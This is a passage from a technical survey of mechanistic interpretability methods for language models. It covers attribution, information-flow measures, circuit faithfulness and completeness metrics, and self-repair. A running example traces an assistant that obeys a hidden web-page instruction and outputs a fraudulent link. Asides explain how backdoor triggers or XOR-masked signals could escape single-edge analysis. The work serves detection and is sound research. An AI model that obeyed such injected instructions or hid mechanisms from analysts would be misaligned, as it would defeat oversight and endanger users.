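2. Compute the importance of every edge into that node, and keep the edges above a threshold, such as 0.03.
3. Move to the nodes at the other end of the kept edges and repeat, down to the input tokens.

Finding the routes takes one forward pass and no second prompt. For 50 IOI sentences it took 5 seconds, while the automated patching search of Conmy and colleagues took 8 minutes. The routes were mostly heads that Wang and colleagues had found by patching, plus several heads that were active on almost every sentence. The extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for sentences with three different names, so they contribute to prediction in general and not to the IOI task specifically.

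Like patching, the subtraction depends on the comparison sentence. In a second task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should give a later year. Changing the first year to end in "01" left the important heads almost unchanged, because the task still requires a number greater than 01. When the year ended in "00", the heads specific to the task became less important.

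If the method traced a route from the assistant's link back to the hidden instruction, the analyst would have a starting point for further investigation that took little compute to find. The method's ranking of components also depends on the text the analyst supplies. In Llama 2-7B, Ferrando and Voita found that the most important heads for addition were among the least important on general web text, so an analyst who used general text to shortlist heads would have excluded them.

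The formula can miss an edge whose vector cancels part of the sum. Add a third vector $z_3 = (-1, 0)$ to the example, so that the sum becomes $(2, 1)$. The new vector reduces the first entry from 3 to 2, but its importance is 0 because its distance from the sum, 4, is greater than the sum's length, 3. A component that suppresses a refusal could be left out of the graph for this reason. The method also holds attention weights constant, so it can show that a head moved something from the hidden instruction but not why the head attended there. A high importance also doesn't show what information the vector carried.

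### Information about a stated variable

To ask what an edge carries information about, the analyst names a variable $M$, the message. For the assistant, $M$ could be 1 if the page contains a hidden instruction and 0 if it does not. The mutual information between $M$ and an edge's value $X$ is

$$I(M; X) = H(M) - H(M \mid X),$$

where $H$, the entropy, measures uncertainty in bits. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about $M$ from seeing $X$. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit.

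The computations inside a trained network are deterministic, so on a single prompt every activation is constant and has zero mutual information with anything. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) therefore takes the randomness from the inputs, treating them as draws from a distribution or a dataset. The result depends on which distribution or dataset is used. If half of the pages contain a hidden instruction, an edge that reveals $M$ perfectly carries 1 bit. If one page in a hundred does, the same edge carries 0.08 bits. If no page does, the edge carries 0 bits. A figure in bits is therefore meaningless without a stated input distribution, and a low figure for a rare trigger may only reflect its rarity.

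Mutual information with a message can also be zero on every edge even when the edges together determine the message. Let the message $M$ and a key $K$ be independent fair bits. One edge carries $K$, and the other carries $M \oplus K$ (XOR), which is 1 when the two bits differ. $K$ is independent of $M$, and $M \oplus K$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever $M$ is, so each edge alone has 0 bits of information about $M$. The pair has 1 bit, because $K \oplus (M \oplus K) = M$. Cryptographers use this arrangement to hide messages. An analyst who tested the edges one at a time would find no information about $M$, but conditioning on $K$ reveals it, since the second edge then determines $M$ and $I(M; M \oplus K \mid K) = 1$.

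Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, built their definition around this example. Write $X_e$ for the value on an edge $e$, and $X_S$ for the values on a set $S$ of other edges at the same time step. Information about $M$ flows on $e$ if at least one choice of $S$ gives

$$I(M; X_e \mid X_S) > 0 .$$

The set $S$ may be empty, so an edge that is informative about $M$ on its own also counts. Conditioning on one other edge is not enough, because two independent bits could mask the message. Conditioning on all other edges also fails. If $K$ and $M \oplus K$ are each sent on two edges, every edge's value is duplicated on another edge, so every edge would score 0.

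With this definition, Venkatesh and colleagues prove that if a node's output depends on $M$, an unbroken path of edges with flow about $M$ connects the input to that node. Plain mutual information doesn't guarantee this. In the XOR example, no edge would have mutual information with $M$ at one step, but an edge at the next step would. However, the definition also counts the edge carrying $K$, even though $K$ is not computed from $M$. No definition based only on observed values can avoid this and keep the guarantee, because $K$ and $M \oplus K$ have exactly the same statistical relationship to $M$.

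Checking every set of other edges is impossible in a language model. The heads in the last layer of GPT-2 small read 144 separate outputs, so each output has $2^{143}$ (about $10^{43}$) possible conditioning sets. Proving that flow is absent is easier, because none of the edges at a step has flow if and only if all the values at that step, taken together, are independent of $M$. One joint test can therefore rule out flow across a whole layer for the chosen distribution. But a language model will rarely pass this test for a property of the prompt, because its activations usually retain traces of the prompt's words.

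### Causal flow

Mutual information does not distinguish causation from correlation. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) gives an example in which a component $Z$ copies one input, $Y$, and ignores another, $X$, but $X$ and $Y$ usually agree. If they agree 95% of the time, $X$ has 0.71 bits of mutual information with $Z$. If they always agree, it has the full 1 bit, and $Y$ adds nothing once $X$ is known, as if $Z$ had copied $X$. The same could happen with the assistant if pages with hidden instructions were longer than the rest, because every component that encodes length would then carry information about the instruction.

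Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed in 2008 to measure flow under interventions. Write $do(a)$ for forcing a variable to the value $a$, whatever its usual causes would have made it. In the form that Lizier and Prokopenko (2018), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, use, the causal flow from $A$ to $B$ while the analyst also sets other variables $S$ is

$$I(A \to B \mid do(S)) = \sum_{s,a,b} p(s)\, p(a \mid do(s))\, p(b \mid do(a,s)) \log_2 \frac{p(b \mid do(a,s))}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid do(s))\, p(b \mid do(a',s))} .$$

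*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) interprets this as the mutual information between $A$ and $B$ when the analyst fixes $S$ and randomises $A$. If the analyst fixes no other variables and observes instead of intervening, the formula becomes ordinary mutual information, as *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) points out. In Ay's example, forcing $X$ to either value leaves $Z$ unchanged, so the causal flow is 0.

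An analyst can set any activation in a neural network, whereas brain researchers can seldom intervene so precisely. To estimate how much information flows from a component to the output, the analyst can record the component's values on many prompts, substitute each value into runs on other prompts, and compute the mutual information between the substituted value and the output. Some of the resulting combinations of activations may never occur naturally, so a large measured flow can reflect behaviour that no prompt would produce.

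The XOR example separates the definitions. Suppose that a later node combines the two edges and outputs $M$.

| Quantity, in bits | Edge carrying $K$ | Edge carrying $M \oplus K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with $M$ | 0 | 0 |
| Mutual information with $M$, given the other edge | 1 | 1 |
| Causal flow from $M$ to the edge, with $K$ set | 0 | 1 |
| Causal flow from the edge to the output | 0 | 0 |
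| Causal flow from the edge to the output, with the other edge set | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row shows that $M$ influences one edge but not the other. The last two rows show that the causal flow from an edge to the output is either 0 or 1 bit, depending on what else the analyst sets. The flow is 0 when the other edge varies freely, because the output is then equally random whether the analyst sets the first edge to 0 or 1.

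Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (*Quantifying causal influences*, 2012) consider Ay and Polani's measure unsatisfactory for the strength of a single edge. They propose cutting the edge, feeding the receiving node a value drawn independently at random from the edge's usual distribution, and measuring how much the joint distribution of all variables changes. This gives 1 bit for both edges in the example, without requiring a choice of which other variables to set. Cutting an edge this way resembles patching it with its value from a randomly chosen prompt.

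Causal and predictive measures can also differ widely outside such toy cases. Lizier and Prokopenko compared them on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each updated to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule based on the cell's own state and its two neighbours' states. The predictive measure, transfer entropy, is the information a neighbour adds about a cell's next state beyond what the cell's own past provides. For influence one cell to the right, transfer entropy averaged 0.08 bits, compared with 0.52 bits of causal flow. Much of the pattern was repetitive, so a cell's past already predicted its next state, even though changing the neighbour would have changed that state. A language model component that duplicates information available elsewhere could likewise score low on a predictive measure and still drive the output.

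Rare triggers remain a problem for causal flow, because the formula weights each value by how often it occurs. Janzing and colleagues discuss an alternative, channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any distribution of input values could produce. If a trigger appears in one of every hundred inputs, an edge that transmits it perfectly has 0.08 bits of mutual information but a capacity of 1 bit. They prefer mutual information because it describes the influence that actually occurs and because data on rare values is sparse. Capacity is more relevant for showing that a hidden mechanism is absent, though it is harder to estimate.

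### Present or used

Researchers often look for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict $M$ from an activation. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) applied probes and causal tracing to transformers trained on comparison and sorting tasks. Causal tracing measures how much a token's representation matters for the correct answer. In models that answered without writing out intermediate steps, the causally important representations were concentrated in the first seven layers. In deeper layers, representations became less important, while the answer became easier to predict with a probe.

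A component can carry information about $M$ that the model doesn't use, or affect how the model uses $M$ without carrying information about it. Venkatesh and colleagues describe a node that correlates strongly with $M$ but whose outgoing weights are all zero, so deleting it changes nothing. They also describe a gate, a node that receives $M$ (0 or 1) and an independent signal $W$, adds them, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The gate outputs $M$ when $W = 0$ and always outputs 0 when $W = -2$. If $M$ itself is also available at that layer, the edge carrying $W$ has no flow about $M$ under their definition, yet deleting it makes the gate always output $M$. A backdoor could work like this, with one component carrying the harmful content and another carrying only the signal to release it, so an analyst who traced only the content would miss the component that controls its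 release.

Such cases show that information and effect don't always agree, but not how often they do. Venkatesh and colleagues trained neural networks on biased data and found that deleting edges with more flow about a protected attribute, such as race or gender, reduced the bias of the output more. As a rule of thumb, they multiplied each node's flow by the size of the outgoing weight, so their measure already includes some evidence that the information is used. The agreement they found makes observed flow a reasonable way to choose where to intervene first.

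Attention knockout is the usual intervention for studying information flow between token positions. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes it as blocking edges between positions in a window of layers to find where information must flow. For the assistant, the analyst could set the attention scores from the answer's position to the words of the hidden instruction to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero after the softmax, and check whether the fraudulent link still appears. The block has to cover a window of layers because a head in a neighbouring layer could otherwise make the same transfer. *Deneb-Vritra* also cites a study by Lean Wang and colleagues, who used this idea on prompts with labelled examples and found that the label words collect information in shallow layers and feed it to the prediction in deep ones.

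If the link disappears, the model's output depended on something from those positions. Knockout does not identify what, because it removes all the information from those positions and shifts attention to other tokens. An interchange intervention, which swaps in activations from a page that differs only in the instruction, better isolates the instruction's effect. If the link remains, the instruction may still be the cause, because its content may have reached the answer through other tokens.

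### Indirect paths through other tokens

*On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (Lee and Clark, 2026) calls the set of all indirect paths between two tokens their runway. In the sentence about Mary and John, 11 tokens lie between "Mary" and the final "to". A path can pass through any subset of them, which gives $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ paths, all but one indirect. The longest has 12 steps, so every path fits into the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. The softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every path has nonzero weight.

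Lee and Clark bound how strongly a small change to the source token $s$ at layer $L$ can affect the destination $d$ after $r$ more layers:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_d^{(L+r)}}{\partial h_s^{(L)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^r \left( \prod_{t=0}^{r-1} \big(I + A^{(L+t)}\big) \right)_{ds},$$

where $A^{(L+t)}$ contains the attention weights of a layer, $I$ stands for the residual connection and $C$ is a constant. Take two layers with the same weights and one token $m$ in between. The destination gives 0.1 of its attention to $s$, 0.5 to $m$ and 0.4 to itself, while $m$ gives 0.6 to $s$. The entry of the product is then 0.64, of which 0.30 comes from the path through $m$. Nearly half of the possible influence is indirect, and the destination's own attention pattern would show only the 0.1. A low attention weight on a hidden instruction is therefore weak evidence that the instruction had no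 effect. The bound is only an upper limit, and the actual influence may be much smaller.

The destination can reduce its attention to $m$, but it cannot remove only the part of $m$ that came from $s$. Lee and Clark argue that redundant information builds up in this way. They changed the attention mechanism to give less weight to tokens that resemble the immediately preceding one. They trained models of 450 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then tested whether the models could retrieve a five-digit number from texts of 1,280 tokens. The modified model succeeded more than 60% of the time and the standard one less than 20%. The result fits their account, but it doesn't show which indirect paths a model used for a given answer.

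Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, keep track of indirect paths with a simpler object. For each token position and layer, they define an information set, which contains the input positions whose content is still accessible there. At the start, each set contains only its own position. A layer can then update the sets in one of three ways:

- **Retrieval:** each head adds the set of the one position that it attends to most.
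- **Global aggregation:** a head collects the whole sequence, so the set becomes all positions.
- **Fixed positions:** a head adds the sets of positions that it selects by their place in the sequence and not by their content.

The induction head uses the first and third rules. After the previous-token head, the set at "Smith" also contains the first "Mary". When the second "Mary" attends to "Smith", its set gains both tokens. For each update, the feed-forward layers need on the order of $\varepsilon^{\,1 - |I| d / E}$ parameters to recover the tokens in a set of size $|I|$ with error $\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of values per input token and $E$ is the width of the vector that stores them. For a fixed error below 1 and a fixed vector width, the number of parameters therefore grows exponentially with the number of tokens in the set.

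The *InfoFlow* framework correctly predicted which tasks would be hard for small trained models. One task was a sum of $D$ terms, each the largest value of some comparison over all pairs of tokens. The framework predicts that a two-layer model needs $D$ heads in each layer. For every $D$ from 2 to 6, models with $D$ heads per layer had errors around $10^{-5}$, and removing one head from either layer raised the error to between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$. Another task required comparing all triples of tokens, which the framework predicts no model of fixed size can do well as sequences grow. At 16 tokens the models had already lost most of their accuracy, and extra heads or width did not help.

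This could help judge, before training, whether an architecture could carry out some hidden computation efficiently. It is less useful for tracing one misbehaviour. With 12 heads, the retrieval rule allows up to 13 positions in a set after one layer and 169 after two, so for a short prompt the sets soon exclude no positions. The sets also describe what information the model can access, not what it uses. Yu and colleagues derived the three rules from synthetic tasks and note that the rules' relevance to real models needs further testing.

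### Why a head attended there

Attribution with fixed attention weights leaves out the step in which a head selects its source, and for the assistant that step may matter most. ACC++, a method from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traces it from a single forward pass:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, one of which attends to the other.
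2. Split the residual stream at the attending token into the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Split the head's QK matrix into separate directions by singular value decomposition. The part of one component's output that lies along one direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, and remove them from the head's input one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the causes. Do the same for the token that receives the attention.
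5. Repeat for the heads that wrote those signals, starting from the components that directly affect the answer.

Step 4 is a local causal test because it recomputes one head's attention weight but not the rest of the model. In separate tests on IOI, Franco and colleagues removed some of the signals from the model itself. This often measurably affected performance, although it barely changed the residual stream.

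On IOI sentences, the average circuit had 154 edges in GPT-2 small and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 639 and 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal based on the texts where it was strongest. They counted a signal as interpretable if a second check accepted its description more often on those texts than on random ones. By this lenient standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

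One ACC++ trace shows how Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at "is" that makes a head in the next layer look for geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the sentence. For the assistant, a similar trace could show which component made a head attend to the hidden instruction, without requiring a matched harmless page. However, ACC++ can identify the MLP that sent a signal but does not trace what caused the signal, and a backdoor's trigger detector could well be in an MLP.

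ACC++ produces one circuit per prompt, so researchers can also use it to test whether a mechanism stays the same when the wording changes. In GPT-2 small, the IOI circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the correct name came first or second. The same name-mover head was active in both groups but received very different signals. It responded to cues for the second item of a pair when the correct name came second, and to more general cues about sentence structure when the correct name came first. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits varied with surface wording instead. An analyst who traced the fraudulent link on one web page would therefore have to repeat the trace on differently worded pages before concluding that the model generally uses the same mechanism.

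## Defining a circuit and its faithfulness

Tracing the flow of information through a model gives an analyst a list of heads and edges. An analyst who calls that list a circuit also claims that these parts produce the behaviour and that the model does not need the rest for it. Researchers usually test this claim by keeping the listed parts, ablating everything else and comparing the result with the full model.

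### The five parts of a circuit claim

The outcome of this test depends on five choices, and a claim about a circuit is incomplete until the analyst has stated all of them:

1. a graph, which determines what can be inside or outside the circuit
2. a subgraph $C$, the proposed circuit
3. a distribution of inputs
4. a rule for the values that replace everything outside $C$
5. a metric that turns the model's output into a number

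In the IOI study, the nodes are attention heads at particular token positions. The subgraph contains 26 heads and covers 1.1% of all head-position pairs, counting each head only at the positions where it matters. The inputs are IOI sentences, the replacement values are means over sentences with three unrelated names, and the metric is the average logit difference.

Changing any of these choices changes the claim. The graph leaves out the MLPs, which run normally throughout the test, so the 26 heads are at best sufficient with every MLP in place. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over the IOI sentences, the means would still have contained the information that one name occurs twice, and the heads that detect this could have seemed unnecessary. If they had measured the probability of "Mary", the circuit would also have needed the components that make the model predict a name at all.

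The 26 heads fall into seven classes, three of which share a row here:

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for the repeated subject) | 4 | Make the name movers attend less to "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
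| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are ablated |

Wang and colleagues tested whether the name movers copy names in general by passing name tokens through each head's OV circuit and the unembedding matrix. For the name movers, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers scored 98% when the sign of their OV circuit was reversed. Wang and colleagues suggest that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which limits the loss when the predictions are wrong.

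### Nodes and edges

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, give an exact rule for running a circuit made of edges. Let $i_{uv}$ be 1 if the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is in the circuit and 0 if not. The analyst runs the model on a clean prompt but sets the input of every component to

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{u} \big( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \big),$$

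where $z'_u$ is the output of $u$ on a corrupted prompt and $z_u$ is its output in the current run. The two can mix, because $u$ may itself have received some corrupted inputs. With every edge in the circuit, this is an ordinary run on the clean prompt. With none, it is equivalent to a run on the corrupted one.

A node circuit has one switch per component instead of one per edge, so a component sends the same output to everything after it. This makes a node circuit a less specific claim than an edge circuit. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, or 1.3% of the graph, and a node circuit that includes the head includes all of them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts circuit size this way. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best method for finding node circuits was 0.27 away from the full model's behaviour on average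 across circuit sizes, while several methods for finding edge circuits were 0.02 to 0.03 away.

A circuit's measured faithfulness depends on the unit (components or edges) used to test it, as well as the unit used to find it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that, under zero ablation in larger models, circuits kept 35–90% accuracy when the selected components retained all their outgoing edges, but at most 0.5% when only the selected edges remained.

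### Replacement values

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists the values that researchers use to replace activations. These values differ in how much information they leave behind.

| Rule | Replacement value | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Nothing, not even constants that later components rely on |
| Noise | The activation after random noise is added to the token embeddings | Whatever the noise does not drown out |
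| Mean | The average over a reference set of prompts | Whatever is constant across the set |
| Resampled | The activation on a paired prompt | Whatever the two prompts share |
| Learned | The constant that minimises the model's loss | Whatever one constant can supply |

The choice of ablation method can change which circuit is correct, even when the algorithm is known. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a program. At each position it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge matters only because it tells an attention head the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling preserves this information, and the circuit needs the edge only under zero ablation, which destroys it. Conmy and colleagues had tested three search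 algorithms that used resampling against the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation method for the search and the reference circuit, and ablated edges throughout, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same issue would arise with the assistant that follows a hidden instruction in a web page. Suppose its system prompt tells it to obey any instructions it reads. If the analyst resamples from a harmless page under the same system prompt, the components that process this system prompt instruction have the same output in both runs and may be left out of the circuit. The circuit would then explain why the assistant reacted to one page and not the other, but not why it obeys web pages at all.

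A circuit found with one ablation rule may fail completely under another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used resampling to find circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions. Under mean ablation, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Circuits that score well under both rules generally include most of the graph, which leaves little to ablate.

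No ablation rule is best for every purpose. Mueller and colleagues found that circuits identified with resampled values did better on real tasks than those identified with means or learned constants. They expected this because the evaluation also used resampled values. In a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, one search method recovered the true edges slightly better with means (0.78) or learned constants (0.77) than with resampled values (0.73), on a scale where 1 is perfect and random circuits scored 0.44. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than patching.

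### The faithfulness score

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit, with everything outside it ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour. Let $m_M$ be the full model's score on the chosen metric, $m_C$ the circuit's, and $m_\varnothing$ the score with everything ablated. Mueller and colleagues use the normalised form

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m_M - m_\varnothing},$$

which is 0 if the circuit does no better than an empty one and 1 if it matches the full model. The IOI circuit has a logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small. If the empty circuit has no preference between the names, $F = 3.10/3.56 = 0.87$, the 87% that Wang and colleagues report. If it preferred the wrong name by 1, the same two values would give $F = 4.10/4.56 = 0.90$.

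$F$ can also be greater than 1. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Each prompt had up to twelve sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" for pleasant and "bar" for unpleasant, followed by a new sentence to label. In Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, they found these steps:

1. Writer heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence to the label that follows it.
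2. At the end of the prompt, reader heads attend to the labels whose class matches the new sentence, and collect them.
3. Copier heads and MLPs in the last layers turn what the readers have collected into logits.
4. Brake heads lower the logit of the label that appeared most recently. Without 24 of these heads, the model's preference for the correct label nearly triples, but it becomes biased towards the last label it saw.

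To test the circuit, Gao and Gao kept the named heads and the late MLPs active at the final position and replaced the output of every other head there with its output on another prompt that used the same pair of labels. Their metric was the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. For labels like "foo" and "bar", their results give the following scores:

| Heads kept, out of 1,152 | Metric | $F$ |
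|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1 |
| None | −0.14 | 0 |
| Random set, about as large as the 79-head circuit | −0.10 | 0.06 |
| 79 named heads | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| 189 named heads | 1.44 | 2.29 |

The circuit of 189 heads favors the correct label far more strongly than the full model does, so a forecast based on it would greatly overestimate the model's preference for that label. The circuit includes the main heads that reduce this preference, but the test removes many late heads outside the circuit that also reduce it. Gao and Gao regard the circuit as complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads there does not reduce performance. However, anyone who reads $F$ as a percentage of success would overestimate how accurately the circuit reproduces the model.

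The test also covers only part of the proposed mechanism. All earlier positions run as in the full model, so the test shows that the named heads can read the labelled examples, but not that these heads are enough to encode the examples. Gao and Gao support the encoding step with separate patching experiments.

Even the choice of paired prompt had a large effect. The first version of the test took replacement values from the same sentences with a different pair of labels, so the values still contained information about the answer. With these values, the circuit of 79 heads scored 0.49 above the full model, but with properly matched prompts it scored 0.28 below. When the replacement values were averages over ordinary text, the named heads did about as badly as random heads or no heads at all.

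### How robust the IOI score is

Wang and colleagues obtained a faithfulness score of 87% for the IOI circuit by mean-ablating whole heads and taking token positions into account. Miller and colleagues varied these choices. The score rose when they ablated edges instead of heads, and fell when they ignored token positions or used resampled activations instead of means. It also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean, and was higher when the correct name came second in the sentence. Ablating edges at specific positions, which best represents the original hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%. Miller and colleagues also found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same method, so faithfulness scores from different studies are rarely comparable.

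The faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after dividing. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85%. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 288%, because the second prompt's percentage is 500%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. On individual IOI prompts, Miller and colleagues found scores as extreme as tens of thousands of per cent.

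An average can also hide errors that cancel. If a circuit halves the model's logit difference on half of the prompts and raises it by half on the others, it can score a perfect 1 without matching the model on any prompt. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids this by comparing the two on each prompt before averaging:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big|\, s(M(x)) - s(C(x)) \,\big|^{k}, \qquad k = 1 \text{ or } 2,$$

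where $s$ is the score on one prompt and 0 is a perfect match. For safety work, the worst prompts matter as well as the average, since misbehaviour may occur on only a few of them.

### Performing the task or matching the model

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use the word faithfulness for two different goals. Some want the components that help the model perform a task, and others want every component that affects it, including those that make it worse. They therefore propose two measures. If $F(C_k)$ is the score of a circuit that contains a fraction $k$ of the edges, then

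$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - F(C_k)\big|\, dk .$$

A higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) means better performance, and a CMD (circuit-model distance) of 0 means a perfect match with the full model. At a size where $F = 1.5$, a circuit counts as better than the full model on CPR, but on CMD it is as far off as a circuit with $F = 0.5$. Both measures combine several circuit sizes, so a method can't score well just because someone picked a favourable size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) also uses both measures.

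How an analyst selects edges often determines which goal the circuit serves. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the size of their effect, whether it helps or hurts performance. They note that keeping only the edges with the most positive effects would produce a better-performing circuit but would leave out components that matter because they lower the model's performance.

An analyst usually needs a circuit that matches the model to explain misbehaviour. Suppose some attention heads push a coding model towards inserting a security hole and others push against it. A circuit selected for producing the hole would leave out the opposing heads and make the model look more dangerous than it is. It would also miss a possible cause of future failures, since an input that suppresses the opposing heads could lead the model to insert the hole.

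The logit difference ignores all tokens except the ones it compares, so a circuit can match it without matching the model's full output. Conmy and colleagues instead compare the probabilities of all tokens using the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions.

### Completeness

A circuit can match the model and still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose that two separate mechanisms can each produce the answer, and the output needs only one of them. A circuit with either one has perfect faithfulness. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to stay similar when the same parts are missing from both:

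$$\big|\, m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K) \,\big| \ \text{is small for every } K \subseteq C .$$

In this example, removing the mechanism that the circuit contains leaves the circuit with nothing, while the full model still answers correctly.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets $K$, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes. It failed when they searched for the most damaging sets one head at a time. The difference then reached as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

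They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness score was even closer to the full model's, differing by 0.1 instead of 0.46, but it did clearly worse when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. The targeted search found about equally large failures in both circuits. So the larger circuit is a better account of the model, although the smaller one does better on faithfulness.

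Their third criterion, minimality, requires that every head in the circuit affect its performance once some suitable set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, but to pass, a head only had to change the logit difference by 1% of its original value.

Many later studies test completeness with less computation by removing the whole circuit from the model and checking whether the behaviour disappears. This applies Wang and colleagues' criterion only to the case $K = C$. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses scores that give a perfect circuit a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In *Circuit Condensation*, which trains models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, cutting the entire resulting IOI circuit reduced accuracy to a median of 0.52, while cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.98.

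### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Logic gates show why common searches produce incomplete circuits. If components A and B feed an output, an OR gate produces it when either is active, an AND gate only when both are active, and an ADDER gate in proportion to how many are active.

| | A OR B | A AND B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate A in a clean run | No change | Output lost | Output halved |
| Restore A in a corrupted run | Output returns | No change | Half returns |
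| Smallest set that reproduces the output | A or B alone | A and B | A and B |
| Smallest set whose removal destroys the output | A and B | A or B alone | A and B |

Most search methods rely on ablation, which misses both inputs of an OR gate if it tests them separately. Some methods remove edges one after another without restoring any, so they detect the second input after removing the first. They keep only the second edge, which is enough for faithfulness but not for completeness.

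Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose running both kinds of search and comparing the results. Edges that only the ablation search finds belong to AND gates, edges that only the restoration search finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. In one of their examples, the output is the sum of an AND gate with inputs $A_1$ and $A_2$ and an OR gate with inputs $A_3$ and $A_4$. If each gate contributes 1, the full model scores 2:

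- The set $\{A_1, A_2, A_3\}$ scores 2 on its own, but removing it from the model leaves a score of 1, because $A_4$ still works.
- The set $\{A_1, A_3, A_4\}$ scores only 1 on its own, but removing it leaves 0.
- All four inputs together score 2, and removing them leaves 0.

In language models, the method typically found OR gates joining backup paths for the same function, and AND gates joining paths for different functions that the model needs together. The two searches must be equally strict, because if one keeps more edges than the other, some ADDER edges are mislabelled as AND or OR.

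Testing components one at a time, even in both directions, misses some kinds of redundancy. Suppose the output appears when at least two of three components A, B and D are active. Ablating any one leaves two active, and restoring any one in a corrupted run makes only one active, so neither test changes the output. The circuit {A, B} would even pass the completeness test that takes less compute, since it produces the output alone and D cannot produce it without them. Only removing part of the circuit exposes the problem, because without A the full model still works through B and D, but the circuit fails.

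### Self-repair

Backup heads resemble an OR gate, except that they change what they do when another component fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this self-repair on IOI sentences in GPT-2 small. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the direct contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups account for much of the repair.

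They also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a useless component. For example, suppose the output is the larger of A = 2 and B = 1, and a third component, N = 1, affects nothing. B and N have the same activation, and ablating or slightly changing either one leaves the output at 2. Once A is ablated, ablating B lowers the output from 1 to 0, while ablating N still has no effect.

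Their method, CoAx, uses this difference. For a set $S$ of components that the analyst suspects have backups, it scores every other component $u$ by

$$\text{effect of ablating } u \text{ after removing } S \;-\; \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ in the intact model}.$$

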